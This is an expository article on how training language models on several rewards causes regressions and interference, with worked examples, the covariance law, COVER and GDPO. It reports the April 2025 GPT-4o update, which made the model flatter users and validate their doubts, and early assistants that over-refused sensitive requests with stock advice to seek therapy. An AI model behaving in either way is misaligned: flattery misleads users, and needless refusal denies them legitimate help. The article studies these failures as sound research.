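# Regressions and interference when language models are trained on several behavioural objectives

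## What behavioural objectives are, and what counts as a regression

Developers train a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Post-training is everything done afterwards to shape how the model behaves, usually in several stages, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A pretrained model given a question may continue with more questions, because web pages often do.

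Post-training targets many behaviours at once. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) grouped these behaviours as helpful, honest and harmless. They wanted the assistant to do the task concisely, ask for missing details, express confidence that matches how often it is right, and politely refuse to assist in dangerous acts. They noted that these criteria sometimes conflict, most plainly when a user wants help with something harmful. A model can also over-refuse, which means refusing a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

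A behavioural objective is one such behaviour together with the data or reward that expresses it in training. The definition includes the data or reward because a reward can be much narrower than its name. In one experiment in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026), the reward for "helpfulness" was the answer's word count divided by 150, capped at 1. The behaviour that developers train can also differ from the one they test. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness in their training data, then asked the people judging the finished models to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

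### From pretrained model to assistant

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. It trains the model on prompts paired with example answers. For InstructGPT, hired contractors wrote the answers, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each example answer more probable, token by token, so the model learns to imitate the examples. Because the data contains no rejected answers, SFT gives the model no direct information about which of two plausible answers people would prefer.

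Reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback supplies that information in two steps. First, people compare answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time, then split each ranking into pairs. Developers then use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability over all the pairs, which raises the scores of preferred answers relative to those of rejected ones.

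In the second step the input is prompts alone. The model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. If π is the model in training and π₀ the model from which it started, the quantity to maximise is the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It penalises the model, in proportion to β, for moving its distribution of answers away from that of the starting model. This keeps the model within the range of answers that the reward model still scores accurately, and stops its answers from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. The penalty is common, though some developers drop it, as in a mathematics run in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

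Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the same kind of preference pairs and does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the model that maximises reward minus KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the model itself, as β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the pairs:

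−log σ( β · log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β · log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns the starting model into the assistant. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the change is larger when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. The starting model stays in the formula as a reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this is how DPO implicitly includes the KL constraint.

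RL can also run without any learned judge when a program can check the answers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on tasks where a program can test correctness unambiguously, chosen partly because noise in a reward model could otherwise dominate the training signal. Such checks work better for code and mathematics than for qualities like tact.

### Why one set of weights carries everything

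A deployed model has to meet several objectives in the same answer. Someone who asks about a drug interaction needs a reply that is true, short enough to read and careful about misuse. A developer cannot get these qualities from different models, because they all have to be present in one text. Developers can train separate models for different kinds of request. Mellum2 is a partial example, since its Instruct and Thinking versions come from separate RL runs that never share weights, but each version still has to be correct and clear and to follow instructions.

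An update meant to train one behaviour therefore changes weights that other behaviours also use. It can alter answers to prompts that were not in the training data, sometimes for the better.

### Regression, interference and trade-off

Regressions, interference and trade-offs each need different evidence. A regression is a measured decline in one behaviour from one version of a model to a later one. Interference is worse performance on one objective caused by training on another, measured against a training run that omits the other objective. A trade-off exists when no attainable model does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

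An invented example shows the difference. Behaviour A is answering factual questions correctly, and behaviour B is keeping to a length limit in the prompt. Each is scored as the percentage of answers that succeed. The four models share one starting point. The fourth was trained on all the training examples used for the second and third, so it received no less training on either behaviour than they did.

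| Model | A: correct answers | B: within the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained (the starting model) | 40 | 60 |
| Trained on A | 80 | 50 |
| Trained on B | 45 | 90 |
| Trained on both | 70 | 75 |

Suppose the developer replaces the starting model with the one trained on A. The score on B falls from 60 to 50, which is a regression if the test is large enough. On a hundred prompts, a ten-point fall could easily be chance. A drop counts as a regression whatever its cause, so a bug in the new version's software could also produce one. If the developer had instead released the model trained on both A and B, users would have seen no regression, because both scores rose.

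That fourth model nevertheless shows interference. It scores 70 on A, compared with 80 after training on A alone, and 75 on B, compared with 90 after training on B alone. A developer who compares new versions only with old ones would miss both losses. The fall in B from 60 to 50 may be interference too, because the starting model was also not trained on A. Confirming this would require a control trained for equally long on neutral text, in case any further training makes the model worse at keeping to length limits.

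Published definitions of interference do not always match this one. Lu and Jiang count an objective as suffering interference when, during a run, it falls from its own peak by more than a noise threshold and more than 15% of its observed range while another objective improves. On its own, that criterion is closer to a regression within a single run. As a further check, they also trained on each objective separately, which provides the comparison required by the definition used here.

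We can show a trade-off by plotting the four models on a chart, with A increasing to the right and B upwards. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both behaviours and better on one. The model trained on both behaviours is above and to the right of the untrained model and therefore dominates it, but none of the three trained models dominates another. The Pareto frontier is the outer edge of the attainable region, made up of the points that no attainable model dominates. It slopes downwards from left to right because a model on it can gain on A only by giving up some B. A model inside the frontier can still improve on both.

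We cannot tell where that edge lies from four scores. If a fifth run, with a different learning rate or proportion of examples, scored 78 on A and 88 on B, it would dominate the fourth model, and most of the interference would have been avoidable. A claim that two objectives trade off is about every model attainable with a given model size, amount of data and computing power. Four runs, or even forty, cannot prove such a claim, but a long search over different methods that keeps ending at the same edge is fair evidence for it.

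Some behaviours are incompatible by definition. For example, no answer can both carry out a harmful request in full and refuse it. Conflicts can also come from how the rewards are defined. Lu and Jiang paired the word-count reward with a conciseness reward for answers shorter than the running average. Once that average drops below the length of a 150-word answer, no answer can earn full marks on both. This is little evidence of whether helpfulness and brevity themselves conflict.

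Frontiers in published charts need the same care. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) plots saved versions of a model from SFT and from DPO and joins the undominated ones into a separate frontier for each method. Each frontier shows the best results that method reached, and another method may do better. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead mathematically derives a frontier between reward and KL distance from the starting model, and compares training algorithms with it. Better training could in principle close the gap between an algorithm and such a limit. These limits are hard to derive for two behaviours that only test prompts can measure.

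### The alignment tax

Much of the literature uses an older name, alignment tax, for capability that a model loses through safety training. Askell and colleagues used it when they asked whether prompting a model to behave well reduced its other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues used it for drops in scores on public language tests after training on human feedback. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the pretrained model's score on a general test suite minus its score after safety training. This difference measures a regression, but if the model also went through other post-training between the two tests, it doesn't isolate the drop caused by safety training.

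The term can also cover more than lost performance. The *alignment tax* reference page on LessWrong, a forum about AI safety, includes extra developer time and computing power in its definition. The blog post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates the performance tax from development and delay taxes. In this account, a performance tax can be negative, when the training improves a capability. The post proposes measuring the tax by the extra computation needed to recover the lost performance. The tax is 100% if a model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned baseline.

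Some definitions assume that the loss they describe is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as general performance that fine-tuning on safety data will "inevitably sacrifice". That would make it a trade-off, but comparing scores from before and after training cannot show that a loss was inevitable.

### Three ways of training several objectives

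Developers can combine objectives in one reward. They score each answer on every objective and then turn the scores into a single number, most simply by a weighted sum, which is called scalarisation. They can also combine objectives in one dataset, where the data mixture, the proportion of examples for each behaviour, affects how much each objective counts, as the weights do in a sum. Or they can train the model on the objectives one after another. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as a sequence of stages, each of which may erode what earlier ones established. Such a loss during later training is called forgetting.

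Real pipelines mix the three. InstructGPT went through SFT and then RL, and its contractors weighed helpfulness, truthfulness and possible harm in the same set of comparisons. One variant added a weighted term to the RL objective that rewarded the model for still predicting pretraining text well. SFT followed by RL remains conventional, according to *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026), although a growing line of work runs the two jointly.

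The training method also determines what a test for interference has to compare. With a combined reward, the comparison run drops one reward from the sum. With a combined dataset, it leaves out one behaviour's examples and keeps the number of the others fixed; otherwise the model trains more on the remaining behaviours, which inflates their scores in the comparison run. In sequential training, the model saved just before the later stage can serve as the comparison, which saves a training run. However, separating the effect of the new objective from that of further training requires a control trained on neutral data.

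## Adding several rewards into one training signal

A weighted sum, the simplest form of scalarisation, combines separate rewards for qualities such as correctness, clarity and brevity into one total for each answer:

s(x, y) = Σ λ_j · r_j(x, y),

where r_j is the reward for objective j and λ_j is its weight. The total carries no record of how an answer earned it, so a correct but rambling answer and a wrong but tidy one get the same treatment whenever their totals agree.

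Sometimes no single answer can maximise every reward. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy case in which an answer is a number y between 0 and 1. One reward, 1 − y², is highest at y = 0, and the other, 1 − (1 − y)², is highest at y = 1. With equal weights, the total peaks at y = 0.5, so the best model for the sum gives that answer every time and earns 0.75 on each reward. Any move from the middle raises one reward and lowers the other. Because the model's answers are all the same, a developer who planned to draw several and pick the best one for each user would gain nothing by doing so.

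Most real rewards conflict less completely than this, but training on a weighted sum of them can still lower one, depending on which answers the model happens to write.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang derived a rule for the direction in which each objective moves. Take one prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the model currently gives to answer y. They treat a training step as a move to the distribution q that maximises

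(average of s under q) − (1/η) · KL(q ‖ p),

where η is the step size and the KL term keeps q close to p. The solution is

p⁺(y) = p(y) · exp(η s(y)) / Z,

where dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula has the same shape as the known result behind DPO, except that it starts from the current model instead of the original one, and a training run repeats the step many times.

When η is small, exp(η s) is close to 1 + η s, and Z is close to 1 + η s̄, where s̄ is the average total over the model's current answers. Dividing one by the other gives

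p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) · (1 + η (s(y) − s̄)).

An answer gains probability if its total is above average and loses it otherwise. To see what this does to objective m, multiply both sides by r_m(y) and sum over all the answers:

change in average r_m ≈ η · Σ p(y) · r_m(y) · (s(y) − s̄) = η · Cov(r_m, s).

The covariance between objective m and the total reward is positive when answers with high totals also tend to do well on m, and negative when they tend to do badly on it. By the covariance law, objective m rises to first order if this covariance, averaged over prompts, is positive, and falls if it is negative. The approximation drops terms of order η², so it holds when the step size η is small.

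Because s is a sum, the covariance splits into parts:

Cov(r_m, s) = λ_m · Var(r_m) + Σ λ_j · Cov(r_m, r_j), with the sum running over the other objectives.

The variance term is never negative, so an objective's own reward can only push its score up. If every answer to a prompt scores the same on objective m, the variance is zero and that reward provides no push. The other terms can be negative and can outweigh the variance term, particularly when the other rewards have large weights. Because all of these terms depend on the answers the model is currently writing, the sign of their sum can change during a run even if the reward weights stay fixed, and an objective that was improving then starts to decline.

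### A worked example

Lu and Jiang use symbols to illustrate the law with a model that writes only two answers. The numbers below are invented. The example uses three rewards, each with a weight of 1, and a step size of 0.5.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Clear | Total | Share before | Share after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, long and unclear | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 48% |
| Wrong, short and clear | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 40% | 52% |

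The odds of the wrong answer start at 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. The step multiplies them by exp(0.5 × (2 − 1)), about 1.65, which raises them to 1.10. The wrong answer's probability is then 52.4%, so accuracy falls from 60% to 47.6%.

The law gives almost the same result without the need to calculate the new distribution. With two answers, the covariance between correctness and the total is the product of the two shares, the gap in correctness and the gap in total: 0.4 × 0.6 × (1 − 0) × (1 − 2) = −0.24. Multiplying this by the step size gives a predicted fall in accuracy of 0.12, to 0.48. The difference of 0.004 from the exact result comes from the terms the approximation drops. The average total rises from 1.40 to 1.52, so a developer who watched only the total would think training was going well. A second step takes accuracy to 0.36 and a third to 0.25.

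The weights determine which of the two answers training favours. If correctness has a weight of 2, both answers receive the same total reward and training favours neither. With a higher weight, accuracy rises while brevity and clarity fall. Because only these two answers are available, training can't improve accuracy without reducing brevity and clarity, or the reverse.

Now suppose that 1% of the time the model writes an answer that is correct, short and clear. This new answer has a total reward of 3, and its 1% is taken from the long correct answer's share. Accuracy still falls at first, to 0.28 after four steps, because the wrong answer scores above average and is far more common than the new one. By then the new answer is common enough to raise accuracy, which climbs back to 0.79 by the tenth step. The objectives did not conflict, since a model that always gave the new answer would score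 full marks on all of them. Real training may not recover so smoothly, because an algorithm can only reinforce answers it has sampled. If it samples 16 answers per prompt, a 1% answer will appear in only about 15% of its groups.

### Nine ways of combining rewards

A better way of combining the rewards might avoid such losses. Lu and Jiang compared nine established methods. Five combine the rewards directly. The simplest of these, which they call Linear, sums the rewards with fixed, equal weights, and the other four adjust the weights or replace the sum. One of those four, the Lagrangian method, treats objectives as constraints, and developers also use it to impose a safety cost. The remaining four of the nine, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, compute a separate gradient for each objective and then combine them.

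Lu and Jiang ran ten methods, including their own, COVER, on three small models, two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and one from its successor, Qwen3. They used MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and kept a fifth of the problems for testing. Each answer could earn a point for a correct result, a point for clarity (a boxed answer with visible steps) and a point for being shorter than the run's average so far. The RL algorithm was a version of REINFORCE, which raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its score.

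Of the 30 runs, 19 met the criterion for interference, which was a marked fall from an objective's peak while another objective improved. In all 19, the objective that fell was accuracy. Eighteen of these runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. The other used the Linear method on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where eight of the ten methods improved accuracy, clarity and brevity together. The choice of model therefore mattered far more than the choice of method.

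Unstable RL could also cause a fall from a peak, so Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward alone. The scores below are end-of-training averages over three runs.

| Rewards used in training | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
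| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

(The starting model gets full marks for conciseness only because there is no running average yet to compare it with.)

Accuracy ended at 0.535 when it was the only objective and at 0.359 when it was trained jointly with the others. This gap of 0.176 is interference in the strict sense, because it is measured against runs without the other objectives. Accuracy still rose under joint training, since the starting model got almost nothing right, so this was not a regression. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model did regress, with accuracy falling from 0.48 to between 0.38 and 0.46 under every method except one that barely changed the model.

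The table also suggests that the conciseness reward lowered accuracy. Training on accuracy alone raised clarity to 0.893, so those two objectives hardly conflict. Joint training cut the answers from 505 tokens to 113, which leaves a small model little room to work through a competition problem. Training on accuracy and clarity without the conciseness reward would test this explanation directly.

Accuracy also fell in two larger models, from 0.67 to 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from 0.74 to 0.51 for Mistral's Ministral-8B, while their answers shrank to about 100 tokens. Accuracy on the same problems rose from 0.31 to 0.80 for Qwen3-8B-Base, whose answers shortened but levelled off at about 650 tokens.

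Equal weights gave mixed results on other tasks. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the pass rate fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, where the model summarises news articles, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as the summaries shrank to about four tokens. The "faithfulness" score rose over the same run because it measured the share of the summary's words that also appear in the reference, and a very short summary can score well by using only words that are likely to appear there. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.85 and clarity reached 1.00.

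### Where the covariance sign fails

Lu and Jiang checked the law against these runs by recording how often each objective had a negative covariance with the total. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, the helpfulness reward had a negative covariance on 42% of training prompts. Consistent with the law, the helpfulness reward ended 0.04 below its starting value, while instruction following gained 0.19.

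Negative covariance did not predict the larger losses. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.50 to 0.36, and the MBPP pass rate also fell, although the covariance was negative on almost no prompts in either case. XSum coverage collapsed with a negative covariance on only 2% of prompts. The covariance also failed to predict a gain in a run on safety data, where helpfulness rose from 0.39 to 0.72 even though its covariance was negative on 29% of prompts and slightly below zero on average.

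Lu and Jiang attribute these mismatches to the law being local, meaning that it describes only one small step. That can't be the whole explanation, because many small steps, each with a positive covariance, ought to add up to a rise. Two other gaps seem at least as important. The derivation lets the probabilities for each prompt change independently, whereas a real update changes weights that all prompts share. The covariances also came from training prompts, while the falling scores came from test prompts. The law explains how training on a summed reward can lower one of its components, but developers can't rely on the sign of the covariance to warn them that a score will fall.

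Lu and Jiang found that the gradients for different objectives rarely pointed in opposing directions, even in models that showed interference. Checking for conflicting gradients would therefore not have predicted the interference any better.

Nor does the law explain why Qwen3 fared better than Qwen2.5. For that, Lu and Jiang turned to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which compares the slope of the training objective with the distance still to go. If V is the average total and V* the best achievable value, the condition is

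½ ‖∇V‖² ≥ μ · (V* − V)

for some positive μ. Where it holds, the slope cannot vanish until V reaches its best value, so training does not stall at a poor solution. Their bound on μ is larger when the model already gives the best answer a fair probability, and smaller when the contributions of different tokens to the gradient cancel out. This agrees with the worked example, where the best answer was too rare to help early on. But they could not compute the required quantities for real models, which would cost too much, so it remains a hypothesis about Qwen3. Even a favourable μ guarantees only that the total improves. One objective can still fall along the way.

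PPO and the related method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) clip each update, which limits how far a token's probability can move at once. Lu and Jiang proved that the law still holds as long as clipping removes little of the update. When they repeated the 30 runs under GRPO, interference was about as common. Their text gives 21 runs with interference, while a caption implies 20, and all but one of these runs used the Qwen2.5 models.

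### What COVER repairs

COVER, short for covariance-floor enforced reweighting, turns the law into a controller. At each step it measures the covariance between an objective's reward and the push, up or down, that the update gives each answer. It keeps a running average c̄_m and compares that with a target c*_m. If the average is below the target, the weight grows:

log λ_m ← log λ_m + η_λ · max(0, c*_m − c̄_m),

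where η_λ sets how fast the weight reacts. If the average is at or above the target, the weight stays put. COVER never lowers a weight, although raising one reduces the share of the others.

COVER helped most on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where accuracy fell by 0.04 from its peak, compared with 0.20 under Linear. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the benefit depended on the target. Accuracy's covariance there was usually between 0.05 and 0.16. Targets inside that range did not help, and in one three-run comparison COVER ended at 0.353 and Linear at 0.359. With a target of 0.40, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435 and the drop from the peak shrank from 0.149 to 0.101.

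At 0.40, though, the covariance never reaches the target, so the controller raises the weight of accuracy at every step, up to 74% of the total, which makes it more like a fixed schedule than a response to problems in training. Conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859, and answers grew from 116 tokens to 189. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective by sacrificing conciseness and does not give a Pareto improvement.

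There is some evidence that the timing of changes in the reward weights matters, as well as their average values. On IFEval, a new run with the weights fixed at their averages from a COVER run reached 0.676 on instruction following, compared with 0.714 with COVER. The spread between repeated runs was about 0.02 for each, so the difference is suggestive at most.

COVER helps least when an objective falls quickly. On MBPP, where the pass rate declined gradually from 0.565, COVER reduced the drop from 0.141 to 0.090, for a final rate of 0.475. On XSum, coverage lost nearly half its value within ten steps. By then the controller had raised coverage's share of the weight to only 35%, and the final score was no better than under Linear (0.053 against 0.054). At 7 billion parameters, COVER with a target of 0.10 reached a final accuracy of 0.45, against 0.30 under Linear, but the Linear runs varied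 so much that the size of this gain is uncertain. A target of 0.40, the best setting for the small model, left accuracy at 0.16 after 210 steps, about half the Linear figure.

### Normalising each reward before adding

Weights are not the only thing that determines how much each reward counts. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, adds up each answer's rewards and converts the totals into advantages:

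advantage = (total − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *GDPO* that this way of calculating advantages discards information when there are several rewards.

Their example has two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the first answer satisfies neither reward and the second satisfies one, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.7071, and the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the second answer satisfies both rewards instead, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same, and training reinforces the second answer no more strongly than when it satisfied only one reward.

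GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) normalises each reward separately within the group, then adds the results. If two answers have total rewards of 0 and 1, they differ on only one reward, so their advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, both rewards contribute, and the advantages are −1.4142 and 1.4142. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

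| Reward totals of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO, before batch scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −1.4142, 1.4142 |

Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO helps when the totals tie. With three answers, one reward might be (1, 1, 0) and the other (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. They state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights it does not. The two rewards' separate advantages are non-zero but exact opposites, so they cancel when GDPO adds them.

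GDPO would not improve accuracy in the worked example either. The wrong answer there beats the right one on two of the three rewards, and all three vary equally across the answers, so normalising them separately leaves the wrong answer ahead. GDPO corrects a loss of detail in the training signal, but it doesn't determine which answer should score higher.

GDPO produced moderate gains over GRPO when Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 30.2% under GRPO to 32.8%, and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. A simpler fix, which keeps GRPO but omits the division by the standard deviation, gave an accuracy of 29.3%, and the model never learned the format.

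The mathematics experiments are closer to Lu and Jiang's. One reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. All the models learned to stay within the limit in about 100 steps, and their correctness dipped meanwhile. Under GRPO, the smallest model's correctness began to decline again after about 400 steps, while under GDPO it kept improving. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a hard American competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

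| Model and length reward | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, plain | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, plain | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, plain | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, only if correct | 55.4% (85.6%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |

With the plain length reward, GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for every model here, by up to 6.3 points of accuracy. Every model was still less accurate on AIME after GDPO training than before, some slightly and others clearly. GRPO was ahead on some easier tests, such as the AMC competition with Qwen3-4B-Instruct (85.2% against 84.3%), so the paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO is a little too strong. AIME has only 30 problems, so a gap of two or three points amounts to less than one problem,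 even though the scores average 16 attempts at each.

### Changing the reward instead of its weight

The last row of that table comes from a different kind of repair. Liu and colleagues first tried lowering the weight of the length reward for DeepSeek-R1-7B. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit, and the rate rose clearly only at 0.25. Length was so much easier to learn than mathematics that the model maximised the length reward anyway. A reward's weight can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on training.

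They then redefined the length reward so that an answer earned it only if it was also correct. In the worked example, the wrong answer would drop from 2 points to 0, below the correct answer's 1, and accuracy would rise from the first step. With this reward and GDPO, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME rose from 55.4% before training to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers fell from 85.6% to 12.3%. Shortening the answers therefore did not require the drop in accuracy to 53.1% seen under the plain reward, although the plain reward did enforce the limit more strictly.

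The new definition also made the effect of changing the weights more predictable. As the weight of the length reward fell from 1.0 to 0.25, the share of overlong answers rose steadily, which had not happened with the plain reward.

Adding a third objective still lowered performance on an existing one. In a programming experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model with and without a reward for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, the extra reward cut the share of faulty programs on the TACO problems from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the rate of passed tests also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%. The pass rate fell on the other three problem sets too, by between 0.2 and 1.8 points. The two runs differed only in this reward, so the drop counts as interference, though a small amount. Under GRPO, adding the same reward raised the pass rate on three of the four sets, so the loss may depend on the method.

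Other researchers have begun to use GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) applies it to a model that answers questions with a search engine, for the reasons Liu and colleagues give. An independent comparison with GRPO would be stronger evidence for GDPO than this adoption. Lu and Jiang did not include GDPO among the nine methods they tested.

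### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a combined reward going wrong in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it made the model markedly more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, describes the update's behaviour more broadly, listing flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

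OpenAI trains such updates with SFT followed by RL, and the RL stage uses many reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. According to the post, the set of signals and "their relative weighting" shape the resulting behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of memory, which carries information about a user between conversations.

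Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. Its "early assessment" was that together they had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier that week, had given the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

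A weighted sum can produce this effect even when the weight on the primary reward stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and that user feedback scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If feedback has a weight of 0.5, the candid answer's total is 0.25 higher. If feedback has a weight of 1, the flattering answer's total is 0.5 higher, and every training step makes flattery more common. In terms of the covariance law, candour now has a negative covariance with the total reward.

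Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users. The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But the A/B test offered only weak reassurance, because the model had been trained partly on user approval and the test measured something close to that. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release tests included no evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

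By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when other metrics look good, and to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback.

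OpenAI judged that the behaviour got worse from one version to the next, but its two posts give no scores for how much and do not establish the cause. Several changes went in together, and OpenAI said only that each "may have played a part". It had seen cases where the memory feature made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The posts give neither the reward weights nor the result of a training run that left out only the thumbs signal, so it remains unclear whether the new reward caused the change, and whether a smaller weight on it would have kept its benefits without the flattery.

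## Helpfulness, harmlessness and over-refusal

Anthropic published separate training runs for helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas comparable runs are missing for the GPT-4o update. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on each objective alone and on mixtures of the two, at seven model sizes.

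### Two datasets that disagree

Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness preferences separately. For helpfulness, hired workers asked a model for help with a task and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful of the two. Training then treated the other answer as the better one. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Later batches added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-teaming comparisons.

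Bai and colleagues trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one kind of data scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on the other, because it had learned a rule that the other dataset contradicts. For example, when someone asks how to rob a bank, the answer with a usable plan looks more helpful, but the harmlessness data from red-teaming marks it as worse.

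Two contradictory datasets need not cause interference if the model can tell which rule applies. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both may first classify the request as reasonable or harmful, then score the answer by the matching standard. Larger models seem to do this better, since their accuracy depended less on the data mixture. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. They also added preferences about summaries to the training data, and large reward models trained on this mixture judged both summaries and conversations as accurately as models trained on only one of the two. The interference between helpfulness and harmlessness was therefore probably not due to a general lack of capacity for a second objective.

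Early in the project, many of the assistants trained against these reward models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, but their helpfulness scores were ordinary.

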